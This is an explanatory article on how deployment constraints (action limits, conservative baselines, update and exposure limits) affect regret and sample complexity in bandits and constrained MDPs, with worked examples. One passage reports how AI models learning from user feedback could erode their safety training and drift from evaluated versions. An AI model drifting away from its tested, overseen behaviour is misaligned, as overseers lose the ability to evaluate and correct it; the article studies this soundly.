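# Does constraining a learning system in deployment slow its useful learning?

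## What it means to constrain a system that is still learning

An adaptive system is a machine or program that keeps changing its behaviour after release, using data gathered while people use it. Examples include a website that learns which of its pages sells best and a social media feed that adjusts to each reader's clicks. Operators usually restrict such systems, for example by forbidding certain actions or by limiting how quickly the system changes and how many users each change reaches. These restrictions prevent harm but can also slow learning, and researchers disagree about how much.

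### Why a learning system has to explore

A web shop might have five designs for its front page. Each time a visitor arrives, the shop's software picks a design and records whether the visitor buys anything. It can't record what that visitor would have done with the other four. If it shows everybody design 1, it will measure that design's purchase rate very precisely but have no data to tell whether design 2 is better. So it has to explore, which means taking an action partly to learn what that action does.

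Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Work on it goes back to the 1930s, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists ad placement and website optimization among its modern uses. In the basic version there are K actions and T rounds. In round t the system picks an action aₜ and receives a reward drawn at random from an unknown distribution that depends only on the action. For the shop, K is 5, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The mean reward of a design, m(a), is its purchase rate.

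A system that tries every action once and from then on picks whichever has the best average so far can settle permanently on a worse action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on learning theory, gives an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and otherwise 0, so it is better, averaging 3/4. But one time in four, the single trial of action 2 gives 0. The system then has an average of 0 for action 2 and 1/2 for action 1, so it never tries action 2 again. For as long as it runs, it gets 1/4 less reward per round, on average, than it would from action 2.

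The problem comes from missing feedback. If the system could observe the reward each action would have given in every round, picking the action with the better average would work well. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up the change in every stock's price at the end of the day. This investor could still track a stock that a rule forbade buying, but the web shop can't learn how design 4 sells if a rule forbids showing it. Whether a restriction reduces what the system learns therefore depends on what the system can find out without taking the forbidden action.

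The simplest improvement on the obvious strategy is to pick an action at random a small fraction of the time. A better method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. An action's bonus shrinks the more it is tried, so the method keeps testing actions with few trials but rarely picks those that have done poorly over many.

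### Regret and sample complexity

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. (In the simplest web shop there is only one situation, so a policy is just a choice of design. If the software can tell phones from laptops, a policy might show a different design on each.) Regret is the total reward lost, over a period, compared with always acting as the best policy would. For a bandit it is

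R(T) = T·M − Σₜ m(aₜ)

where M is the mean reward of the best action and the sum runs over all T rounds. The first term is what the shop would expect to earn by showing the best design to every visitor. The second is what it could expect from the designs it actually showed. If it shows a 4% design to 1,000 people when a 5% design exists, that adds 10 sales to its regret.

The rate at which regret grows matters most. A system whose regret grows in proportion to T has stopped learning, or never started, since it loses as much on its thousandth day as on its first. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret grows no faster than about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) with random exploration and √(K·T) with the upper confidence bound. For five designs and a million visitors, those expressions come to roughly 17,000 and 2,200. The way a system explores can therefore matter a great deal, apart from how much exploring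 its operators allow. Some loss is unavoidable because regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains.

Sample complexity counts trials instead of losses. It is the number of trials a system needs to find a policy within a stated distance ε of the best, with a stated probability 1 − δ of success:

V(chosen policy) ≥ V(best policy) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

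V stands for the average reward a policy earns. A rough figure for the shop follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of n outcomes is likely to stray from the true mean. It is enough to show each of the K designs to n visitors, where

n = 2·ln(2K/δ) / ε²

With five designs, a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n is about 106,000 visitors per design, or 530,000 in all. This number is cautious because the inequality holds however noisy the purchases are, and a shop with low purchase rates can usually manage with far fewer. Because ε² is in the denominator, halving the tolerance requires four times as many visitors.

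### When actions have consequences

In a bandit problem, the page one visitor gets has no effect on the next visitor. Many systems are not like that. A delivery robot that turns left ends up in a different street, and a discount today changes what a customer will pay next week. The Markov decision process allows for this. It has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. Over a run of H steps, the value of a policy π is

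V(π) = E[Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ)]

where E is an average over everything left to chance. Regret carries over directly: for each run, take the value of the best policy, subtract the value of the policy the system used, and add up the differences.

The constrained Markov decision process keeps a second running total. Every step now has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, for instance 1 whenever the robot comes too close to a pedestrian. The task is to

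maximise V(π) subject to C(π) = E[Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ b

where b is the cost the operator is willing to accept. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build their account of safe reinforcement learning on this formulation. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can respect it and still have a bad run now and then; stricter versions apply the limit at every step. There is also a difficulty that the formula does not show. A system that is still learning does not yet know the costs or the probabilities, so it may break the limit in the course of finding out where the limit lies.

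### Four kinds of constraint

In practice, restrictions on a learning system, including cost limits, fall into four groups that interfere with learning at different points.

Constraints on actions remove some of the system's options. For example, the shop may refuse to test any page that hides the delivery charge. If the software learns only from its own actions, it then cannot learn how well such a page would have sold.

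Constraints on performance set a minimum for the system's results without ruling out any option. They need a baseline policy, a known and acceptable way of acting that the system can always fall back on. For the shop, this is its old front page. The shop might require that total sales never fall below 95% of what the old page would have earned. Theorists call this type of rule a conservative constraint. The software can then try a design that might sell poorly only when total sales are far enough above the minimum to cover the loss.

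Other constraints apply to updates. An operator may hold the policy fixed for a stretch of use, which theorists call a batch, and then update it once, or may limit how far a single update can move the policy. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) suggests a rule of this sort for AI models. A model in use would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and too much drift would trigger a new evaluation. The system still receives new data under a rule like this, but the data takes longer to change the policy.

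Constraints on exposure limit how many people each change reaches. The usual form is staged release, in which an update goes to a small share of users first and then to more if no harm appears. A design shown to 1% of visitors produces 1% as many observations per day as one shown to everyone.

### Three ways to measure the cost

Someone who complains that a restriction "slows learning" could mean that the system takes longer to reach a given level of performance, loses more reward on the way there, or ends up performing worse. Sample complexity corresponds to the first, although it counts trials and most operators care about days. Regret measures the second. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives the example of a system that recommends medical treatments, where regret covers the treatments given to all patients, including those treated before the system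 had learned what was best.

A constraint can change one measure of learning and not another, as the web shop shows. Suppose 10,000 people visit each day. The old page sells to 4% of them, and the four new designs would sell to 3%, 3%, 4% and 5%, though nobody knows this yet. The shop tests every design on at least 10,000 visitors and then shows the winner to everyone. At these purchase rates, the test picks the 5% page more than 999 times in 1,000. With no restriction, the software splits visitors evenly and finishes in five days. If a constraint on exposure limits the new designs to 8% of visitors in total, each new design gets 200 visitors a day instead of 2,000, and the test takes 50 days.

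| | No restriction | New designs limited to 8% of visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Days until everyone sees the best page | 5 | 50 |
| Expected sales lost by then | 600 | 5,100 |
| Purchase rate from then on | 5% | 5% |

The cap makes the wait ten times longer because people see the new designs at a slower rate, but it doesn't change final performance or the number of people who have to see them, which is 40,000. The 5,100 lost sales matter less the longer the shop keeps using these designs. They are 17% of what the best page would sell in the first 60 days, and less than 3% of the 182,500 sales it would make in a year.

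A constraint on actions could do the opposite. If the shop had banned the 5% page from the start, the test of the other four would have finished in four days, a day sooner than with no restriction. The shop would then have sold to 4% of its visitors permanently, losing 100 sales a day. A loss like this may not show up in regret, because researchers often compare a constrained system with the best policy that the constraint permits. By that comparison, the shop would be doing as well as possible.

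The figures so far leave out harm. Suppose one of the new designs has a fault that leaks visitors' addresses, and the shop notices at the end of the first day. By then, 2,000 people have seen the faulty page without the cap, or 200 with it. With the cap, the shop gives up about 4,500 extra sales and spares 1,800 people, so the cap is worthwhile if each exposure does more damage than about two and a half sales are worth. Useful learning here means improvement on the system's intended task minus the harm done while learning it, so the shop with the cap may well do more useful learning even though it learns more slowly.

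### Which AI systems keep learning in 2026

The best-known AI models do not learn in use. Their developers train them, freeze the weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), test the result and release it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing model name and releases each new version under a new name. The software around the model, including its safety filters, can still change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes a fixed snapshot that developers can use to keep that model's behaviour consistent. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

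Systems whose weights do change in use tend to have narrower jobs and plenty of quick feedback. The coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes social media feeds as more or less an existing case of AI that learns continuously. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used data from Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years, to test models that predict maintenance needs. A model that trains on a new configuration tends to lose accuracy on the old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Methods designed to prevent forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration.

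Forgetting is one reason the big developers hold back from letting models learn after release. A model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so learning from users could erode it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that sometimes refuses risky requests. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from user satisfaction refuses less and less, even if no one attacks it. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning after release. It expects routine weight updates to come later than the cheaper methods, because companies would first need good ways to check an update and undo it.

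Methods that change a system's behaviour without updating its weights blur the line between frozen and learning systems. A model with frozen weights can keep notes on its users, or revise its own written instructions, and act differently next month as a result. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents of this kind, whose behaviour depends on records that build up from one session to the next. They count as adaptive systems here because their behaviour changes with use. A series of frozen models can also be adaptive, though more slowly, if the developer trains each version partly on a batch of feedback about the previous one, collected over months.

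### Three views of the cost

There are three main views of how constraints affect learning, each supported by theorems. The first is that constraints keep the system from getting information it needs, so it learns more slowly or never finds the best policy. The second is that the total harm to learning is limited and comes early, so it matters less the longer the system runs. The third is that the right constraint speeds up learning by ruling out options that aren't worth trying.

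## The view that constraints withhold information the system needs

A system that learns only from its own actions may never find out that a forbidden action is safe and better than anything it does now. This problem is most serious when the operator allows only actions that the system can already show to be safe.

### How a safe set grows and where it stops

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called SafeOpt for problems in which a single bad trial does harm. One example is choosing how to stimulate the spinal cord of a patient recovering from an injury, where some settings are painful. Each setting x has an unknown true score f(x), and each trial gives a noisy measurement of that score. The algorithm must never try a setting whose true score is below a threshold h.

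SafeOpt must be given a seed, meaning at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit L on how quickly the score can change between similar settings (a Lipschitz constant). If x′ is a safe setting, then a setting x at distance d(x′, x) from it must score at least f(x′) − L·d(x′, x). If that number is h or more, x is safe too. Trying x may then show that settings further away are safe. The safe set consists of the settings that current evidence shows to be safe.

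Suppose a muscle stimulator has settings from 0 to 10, and a therapist uses one setting per session. Each session gets a score for the muscle's response, with points off for discomfort. A score below 2 means pain, so h = 2. The therapist knows that the scores of neighbouring settings differ by at most 2 points (L = 2) and that setting 1 is safe. Suppose also that the readings are exact.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
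|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Safe? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Provably safe, starting from 1? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Setting 1 scores 4, so its neighbours must score at least 2, which makes settings 0 and 2 safe. Setting 2 scores 5, which proves that setting 3 is safe, and setting 3 scores 4, which proves that setting 4 is safe. But setting 4 scores only 3, so setting 5 could score as little as 1, and the safe set stops growing at setting 4.

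The best setting within reach is 2, with a score of 5, while the best safe setting is 10, with a score of 8. The patient therefore loses at least 3 points in every session, and regret is at least

R(T) ≥ 3T

after T sessions. That is 3,000 points after 1,000 sessions and 30,000 after 10,000. More data doesn't help, because the therapist already knows the exact scores of settings 0 to 4.

A defender of the rule could correctly reply that the learner loses nothing useful by being barred from settings 5 and 6, which hurt the patient and must never be used. But the therapist also avoids settings 7 to 10, which are safe, only because their safety hasn't been proved. Evidence from elsewhere would solve this problem. If a trial on other patients had shown that setting 9 was safe, one session at that setting would give a score of 7 and prove that settings 7, 8 and 10 were safe too. How much the learner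 loses therefore depends heavily on what the operator knows at the start.

Even a safe gap can stop the therapist. If settings 5 and 6 scored 2.5 instead of 1, every setting would be safe, but the therapist would still have to stop at 4, because a score of 3 there would leave open a score of 1 at setting 5. A finer dial would help here. With quarter steps, each move could lower the score by at most half a point, so the therapist could cross the gap as long as every score on the way was at least 2.5. But a finer dial wouldn't get the therapist across a gap that really is painful.

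With noisy readings, a system can learn a score only to within some error ε. Sui and colleagues define the settings that a system can add to a safe set S in one step as

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

Repeating this step until no new settings join the set gives the largest set the system can reach. Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm can guarantee finding the best setting overall, and they make the best setting in the reachable set SafeOpt's target. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting whose score is within ε of the target's. The number of trials this takes grows with the size of the reachable set.

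To find the best setting it can safely reach, SafeOpt has to test some settings that look unattractive. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each setting's score with a margin of error. Among the settings in the safe set that might be the best or might show that others are safe, it tests the one with the widest margin of error. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that always tests the most promising safe setting. On 100 randomly generated functions, the simpler method did worse on average because it sometimes neglected low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck.

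They also ran an algorithm with no safety limit on the same functions. On average, it found better settings than the best that any safe method could have reached, which is direct evidence that the limit withheld something useful. It also tried some unsafe settings along the way. The result was different with real film ratings and the threshold set at the average rating. All three methods soon found a film that the user rated as highly as any within reach. Ratings run only from 1 to 5, so a user may well have several favourites, and a system that misses some of them loses little.

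### Attempts to cross the gap

Later methods relax some of SafeOpt's assumptions, but what they can reach is still limited. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to robots that must satisfy several safety constraints at once. It includes a proof that the safe set grows after a finite number of trials unless growth is impossible. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) removes the need for the constant L by judging safety from the Gaussian process alone. The method still looks for the best setting within the largest set it can reach from the seed.

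*GoSafe* (2021) describes a bolder method in which a robot can try settings outside the safe set and stop the experiment early if it gets close to danger. A therapist could likewise try setting 7 and end the session at the first discomfort, provided that pain builds up slowly enough to stop in time. This enlarges the reachable set, but GoSafe finds the best setting overall only if that set includes it.

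For systems that move around, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also requires that the system be able to travel safely to a new state and back before that state joins the safe set. Under this rule, a robot would not enter a room that was itself safe if it might be unable to leave.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, generalise the problem. They point out that learning without any violations is impossible unless someone supplies an initial set of safe actions. They then define a measure of the conflict between earning reward and learning about the constraint while staying safe. If this measure stays large on average, they prove, no safe algorithm can make its average regret shrink towards zero. The stimulator is a simple case of this. (A conservative constraint, which limits total losses, would not trap the therapist in the same way because it doesn't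 permanently rule out any setting.)

### When the safest policy barely meets the limit

A constraint can slow learning even when the system is free to try everything. The delivery robot described earlier has a limit b on C(π), the average number of times per run that it comes too close to a pedestrian. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, work out how many runs a system needs to find a good policy under this kind of limit. That number depends on whether the operator will accept a policy that slightly exceeds the limit.

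Let V* be the average reward of the best policy that respects the limit, and ε the permitted error. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm must return a policy π with

V(π) ≥ V* − ε and C(π) ≤ b + ε

Under strict feasibility, the second condition becomes C(π) ≤ b, with no allowance for error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of runs needed is

relaxed: S·A·H³ / ε²
strict: S·A·H⁵ / (ε²·ζ²)

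Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in a run. Rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, so neither can total more than H. The remaining symbol, ζ (zeta), is the safety margin of the policy with the most room, which theorists call the Slater constant:

ζ = max over π of [b − C(π)]

The relaxed result counts against the view that constraints slow learning. Even without a cost limit, no algorithm can guarantee a near-best policy in fewer than about SAH³/ε² runs, so a limit with a small tolerance adds almost nothing to the number of runs needed. The strict bound is larger by a factor of (H/ζ)². If the robot takes 20 steps per run (H = 20) and may come too close to a pedestrian an average of twice per run (b = 2), this factor depends on how crowded the streets are.

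| Close passes per run under the safest policy | Safety margin ζ | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 40,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and a particular robot may need far fewer runs. But the strict bound depends heavily on the margin. It is 400 times higher in the busiest streets, where even the safest policy averages 1.9 close passes, than in the quietest.

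The factor comes from the precaution that makes the final policy safe. Because cost estimates are never exact, the algorithm uses a slightly lower limit than b, b − g. It could meet this limit by following the best policy in most runs and the safest policy in a fraction g/ζ. Each run under the safest policy may earn up to H less reward, so the average loss is at most gH/ζ. For this loss to stay within ε/2, g must be at most ζε/(2H). The algorithm must therefore estimate costs to within about ζε/(2H) instead of ε. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, which gives the factor (H/ζ)², up to a constant.

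### Why a better algorithm would not help

No algorithm can avoid this slowdown in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) explains why with a choice between two actions. In terms of costs, action 1 has a reward of H and a cost of b + ζ, which is over the limit of b, and action 2 has no reward and a cost of b − ζ. The best policy picks each action half the time, so its average cost is exactly b and its average reward is H/2.

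Suppose the system overestimates the cost of action 2 by a small amount e. To be sure of meeting the limit, it has to pick action 2 with probability ζ/(2ζ − e) instead of 1/2, which loses about He/(4ζ) in reward. With H = 20 and an error of 0.01, the loss is 0.025 when ζ = 2 but about 0.5 when ζ = 0.1. When the margin is thin, a small error in the estimated cost loses a lot of reward, so the system needs much better estimates.

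Vaswani and colleagues turn this idea into a proof. They construct a family of problems that each differ from a reference problem only in the outcome of one action in one state. An algorithm that reliably returns a near-best policy within the limit has to tell these problems apart, which takes about the number of samples given by the strict bound. Their proof covers systems with a simulator, which can test any action in any state. Liu and colleagues extend it to systems that learn by acting. If such a system could learn with fewer runs, someone with a simulator could imitate those runs and learn from fewer samples than Vaswani and colleagues proved necessary.

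Strict limits also require more samples than relaxed ones in other versions of the problem. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study systems that run indefinitely. They prove that strict feasibility unavoidably multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ², a factor that is absent from the relaxed bound. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, consider several limits at once. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of limits when small violations are acceptable and to its cube when they are not, so ten limits would multiply it by 10 or by 1,000. A better algorithm might need fewer samples.

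### A safe final policy is different from safe learning

In these results, "strict" describes only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, so the system may still be unsafe while it learns. Liu and colleagues' algorithm underestimates uncertain costs so that it will explore. The policy it returns is a random mixture of all the policies it tried, and this mixture can meet the limit on average even if some of those policies exceeded it. The robot might come too close to pedestrians on many of its early runs.

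SafeOpt, by contrast, avoids unsafe settings in every trial. The two constraints therefore hinder learning in different ways. The therapist can never test the better settings, whereas the robot can go down any street but needs a great many runs to establish that its final policy meets the limit. The robot would still need precise estimates if it also had to stay safe on every run.

An operator willing to give up a little reward for safety can avoid needing much of the extra data, but this works well only when the margin ζ is wide. Suppose the robot's operator sets the limit at 1.9 close passes per run and accepts an error of 0.1. The final policy will then average no more than 2, and the smaller, relaxed bound applies. In the quietest streets, where ζ = 2, the lower limit reduces reward by at most 0.1 × 20/2 = 1 point per run, out of a possible 20, plus the permitted error of 0.1. In the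 busiest streets, the same calculation gives a possible loss of all 20 points, so it guarantees nothing.

### When the system has to learn the limit itself

A session at one setting gave the therapist information only about similar settings. In problems with more structure, a system can learn about a forbidden action from the actions it is allowed to take. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies such a problem. One of its motivating examples is a power company that uses prices to manage demand, lowering its costs without overloading the grid.

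Each action is a list of d numbers, x, such as the prices in d districts. Its expected loss is μ·x, which means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in an unknown list μ and adding up the results. In every round the action must also satisfy

μ·(Bx) ≤ c

where B is a known table of numbers and c is a known limit. The company doesn't know μ, so it doesn't know exactly which prices are safe, and it never observes the left-hand side directly. But every observed loss tells it something about μ, and therefore about all prices, including those it hasn't dared to set.

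Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts by choosing at random from a small set of actions known to be safe. It then works out which values of μ fit the data and considers only actions that would be safe under all of them. It picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable value of μ. This restriction may exclude the best action, and Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety".

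How much this matters depends on the slack, which is how far the best action stays below c. If there is slack and the company knows how much, it only has to explore until its estimates are accurate enough to show that the best action is safe. The number of rounds this takes grows no faster than the logarithm of T, although it roughly quadruples when the slack is halved. Regret then grows at about √T, the same rate as with no safety limit.

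If the best action lies exactly on the limit, or the company doesn't know the slack, the guarantee is weaker and regret may grow at about T^(2/3). This rate comes from balancing two sources of regret. Exploring for n rounds adds about n to regret and leaves the edge of the safe set uncertain by about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n over the remaining rounds. The two are equal when n = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is about 1,000 with known slack and 10,000 without.

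In the favourable case, there is slack at the best safe action. When the loss is linear and any mixture of two available actions is also available, this slack means that no available action would do better even without the limit. Safe-LUCB therefore matches the usual rate only where the limit excludes nothing better. In the unfavourable case, average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, so the company's prices approach the best safe ones, whereas the therapist stays 3 points short.

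Later algorithms recovered the √T rate without slack, under somewhat different conditions. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, assume that the system gets a noisy reading of the constraint after each action and can scale any action down towards doing nothing. Their algorithm picks the most promising direction, even if it might be unsafe, and then goes only as far as it can prove to be safe. It therefore learns about the limit while earning reward, without a separate exploration period. Its regret grows at about d√T, and Hutchinson and colleagues list earlier algorithms with the same rate. Sridharan and Yoo also reach √T for linear constraints, where the best earlier result they know of was T^(2/3). In their setting, the system finds out after each round what every action would have lost.

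A thin margin can still slow learning considerably. Hutchinson and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to 1/b, where b is the limit on the constraint. In their setting, doing nothing counts as zero against that limit, so b is the margin by which doing nothing stays inside it. Halving b doubles the bound, so the system may need four times as many rounds to bring its average regret down to a given level. In the strict bound for the robot, the number of runs also quadruples when ζ halves.

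Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can beat T^(2/3) in their original setting, where the company gets no reading of the constraint. Unless someone proves that none can, the slower rate may be due to a weakness in Safe-LUCB rather than to the safety requirement itself.

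## The view that the cost is a limited sum paid early

A conservative constraint lets the system take any action once it has built up enough reward to offset a bad result. In the simplest problems, the constraint adds a limited amount of regret, mostly early on, and that amount barely grows however long the system runs.

### Saving up for the first trial

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its landing page but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. It has K alternatives to a baseline action whose mean reward is μ₀. All mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. If α is the share that the company is willing to lose, the constraint is

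m(a₁) + … + m(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t, for every round t

The budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never fall below zero. Each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each round of an action that gives no reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀.

Suppose the baseline's average reward is 0.5 and α = 0.1. Each baseline round then yields 0.05 more than the constraint requires. The system has no evidence about an untried action, so it must assume that the first trial will yield nothing and use up 0.45 of this surplus. It therefore needs nine baseline rounds before that trial. In general the number is (1 − α)/α, whatever the baseline's average reward. If the web shop had to keep 95% of its old page's sales, 19 visitors would see the old page before one saw a new design.

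### Two ways to use the budget

The obvious method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, starts by playing the baseline until the budget would cover the upper confidence bound method's entire regret, which grows no faster than about √(KT). It then explores with no further checks.

Conservative UCB alternates between saving budget and exploring. In each round, the upper confidence bound method proposes an action. The algorithm then estimates the budget pessimistically, valuing the proposed trial and every past trial at the lower end of the range that probably contains that action's mean reward. It takes the proposed action if the estimate is zero or more, and otherwise plays the baseline.

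These estimates are very cautious at first. Suppose there are four alternatives, the system wants 95% confidence, and one alternative averages 0.6. With the simpler of two formulas that Wu and colleagues give for the ranges, that action needs the following number of baseline rounds to cover its trials:

| Trials of the 0.6 action | Lower end of its range | Estimated drain on the budget | Baseline rounds needed so far |
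|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 45 | 900 |
| 700 | 0.34 | 78 | 1,570 |
| 1,500 | 0.41 | 56 | 1,120 |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

For about the first 100 trials, the system treats the action as if it earned nothing. As the range narrows, the estimated value of all the earlier trials rises too, and the estimated drain peaks at about 78. By then the system has played 1,570 baseline rounds, and it never needs another for this action. Each of those rounds earned 0.1 less than the better action would have, so the total loss is about 157, whether the system runs for ten thousand rounds or ten million.

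### Why one method adds to regret and the other multiplies it

The same reasoning works for any number of actions. Let Δᵢ be the gap between action i and the best action, and let L be a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of T. The upper confidence bound method stops choosing action i after about L/Δᵢ² trials. Valued pessimistically, each trial reduces the budget by at most Δᵢ plus the uncertainty about the action, so the trials together reduce it by about L/Δᵢ. The system needs about L/(Δᵢαμ₀) baseline rounds to offset this reduction.

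Each baseline round loses Δ₀, the gap between the baseline and the best action. If action i is about as bad as the baseline or worse, Δ₀/Δᵢ is at most about 1, and the added regret is at most about L/(αμ₀). If action i is much better than the baseline, it soon starts to pay for itself, like the 0.6 action in the table, and the same limit applies. Adding up the K actions gives, apart from constants,

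R(T) ≤ √(K·T·L) + K·L/(αμ₀)

The first term is the usual regret, and the second is the penalty for the constraint.

BudgetFirst has to build up a budget of √(KT) at αμ₀ per round, which takes √(KT)/(αμ₀) rounds. Each of these rounds can lose a fixed amount of reward, so the constraint multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Most of this budget is not needed, because late in a long run the usual regret comes mainly from actions that are almost as good as the best one, and these don't use up any of the budget.

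With four alternatives and αμ₀ = 0.05, the formulas give these figures, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Rounds | No constraint | BudgetFirst | Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 280 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 40,000 | 2,080 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 400,000 | 20,080 |

The missing constants matter in short runs. Suppose the four alternatives give rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With all the constants restored and the sharper of the two formulas for the ranges, until about round 75,000 Wu and colleagues' bound on regret is higher than the regret from never trying anything new. A shop with 10,000 visitors a day would reach that round in about a week, but a clinic with ten patients a day would need about 20 years. The actual regret may be much lower than the bound, but for those 20 years the theorem doesn't guarantee that the clinic would do better than if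 it never tried anything new.

### How much of the penalty is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the constraint has, on some problem, regret of at least the larger of

√(KT)/7.2 and K/(51·αμ₀)

Suppose every alternative is slightly worse than the baseline, except that one of them may be slightly better. The system has to try each alternative many times to find out, and it loses reward on most of these trials. If α is small enough, the losses would exceed the total allowed over the whole run, so the system can't reliably find the better action.

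Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore the best possible, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But the proof establishes little about loose constraints. With four alternatives, a baseline of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the second expression is larger only when α is below about 0.6%, so at α = 10% the proof doesn't show that the constraint must increase regret.

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with the rewards just described, averaging about 4,000 runs for each result. At α = 0.1, Conservative UCB ended up doing nearly as well as the unconstrained method. In runs of 10,000 rounds, its regret rose as α approached zero. Conservative UCB did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the baseline's reward. An earlier algorithm that had to meet the constraint only in the last round had lower regret than Conservative UCB but broke the constraint in the early rounds.

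The proven penalty rises to about K·L²/(αμ₀)² when rewards follow no fixed pattern and an opponent may even choose them to mislead the system. The system may then have to use the baseline until its savings, αμ₀t, overtake a possible regret of √(Kt), which happens at about t = K/(αμ₀)². In the example that is 1,600 rounds, compared with a penalty of 80 in the table's terms. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could remove the difference.

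### A percentage grows with time, but a fixed sum does not

The penalty stays small relative to total regret because the allowed loss keeps growing. A system allowed to lose up to 10% of the baseline's reward can lose ten times as much over a million rounds as over 100,000, while the loss it needs for exploration hardly changes.

This advantage disappears if the operator allows a smaller percentage loss for a longer run. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/Tᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the penalty grows as Tᵃ in the worst case. In the example, with a million rounds, the penalty is 2,000 at α = 0.4%, which equals the usual regret, and 80,000 at α = 0.01%. When α is one in a million, the system may lose only half a unit of reward in the entire run, and it has to play the baseline 999,999 times before its first trial. An operator who allows the same total loss however long the system runs is in effect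 choosing an α that shrinks as the run gets longer.

The exception is when the baseline is already close to the best action and the alternatives are clearly worse. The system then loses little reward while it uses the baseline to build up room to explore, and it discards the alternatives quickly once it tries them, so even a very small α reduces total reward only slightly.

### Protecting a baseline when feedback is complete

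The investor described earlier, who can look up every stock's price, can protect a baseline with far less added regret than the shop. According to Wu and colleagues, such an investor can keep the total loss relative to a fixed default below a constant, with essentially no increase in regret relative to the best choice. Unlike the shop, the investor gives up no information by sticking to the default.

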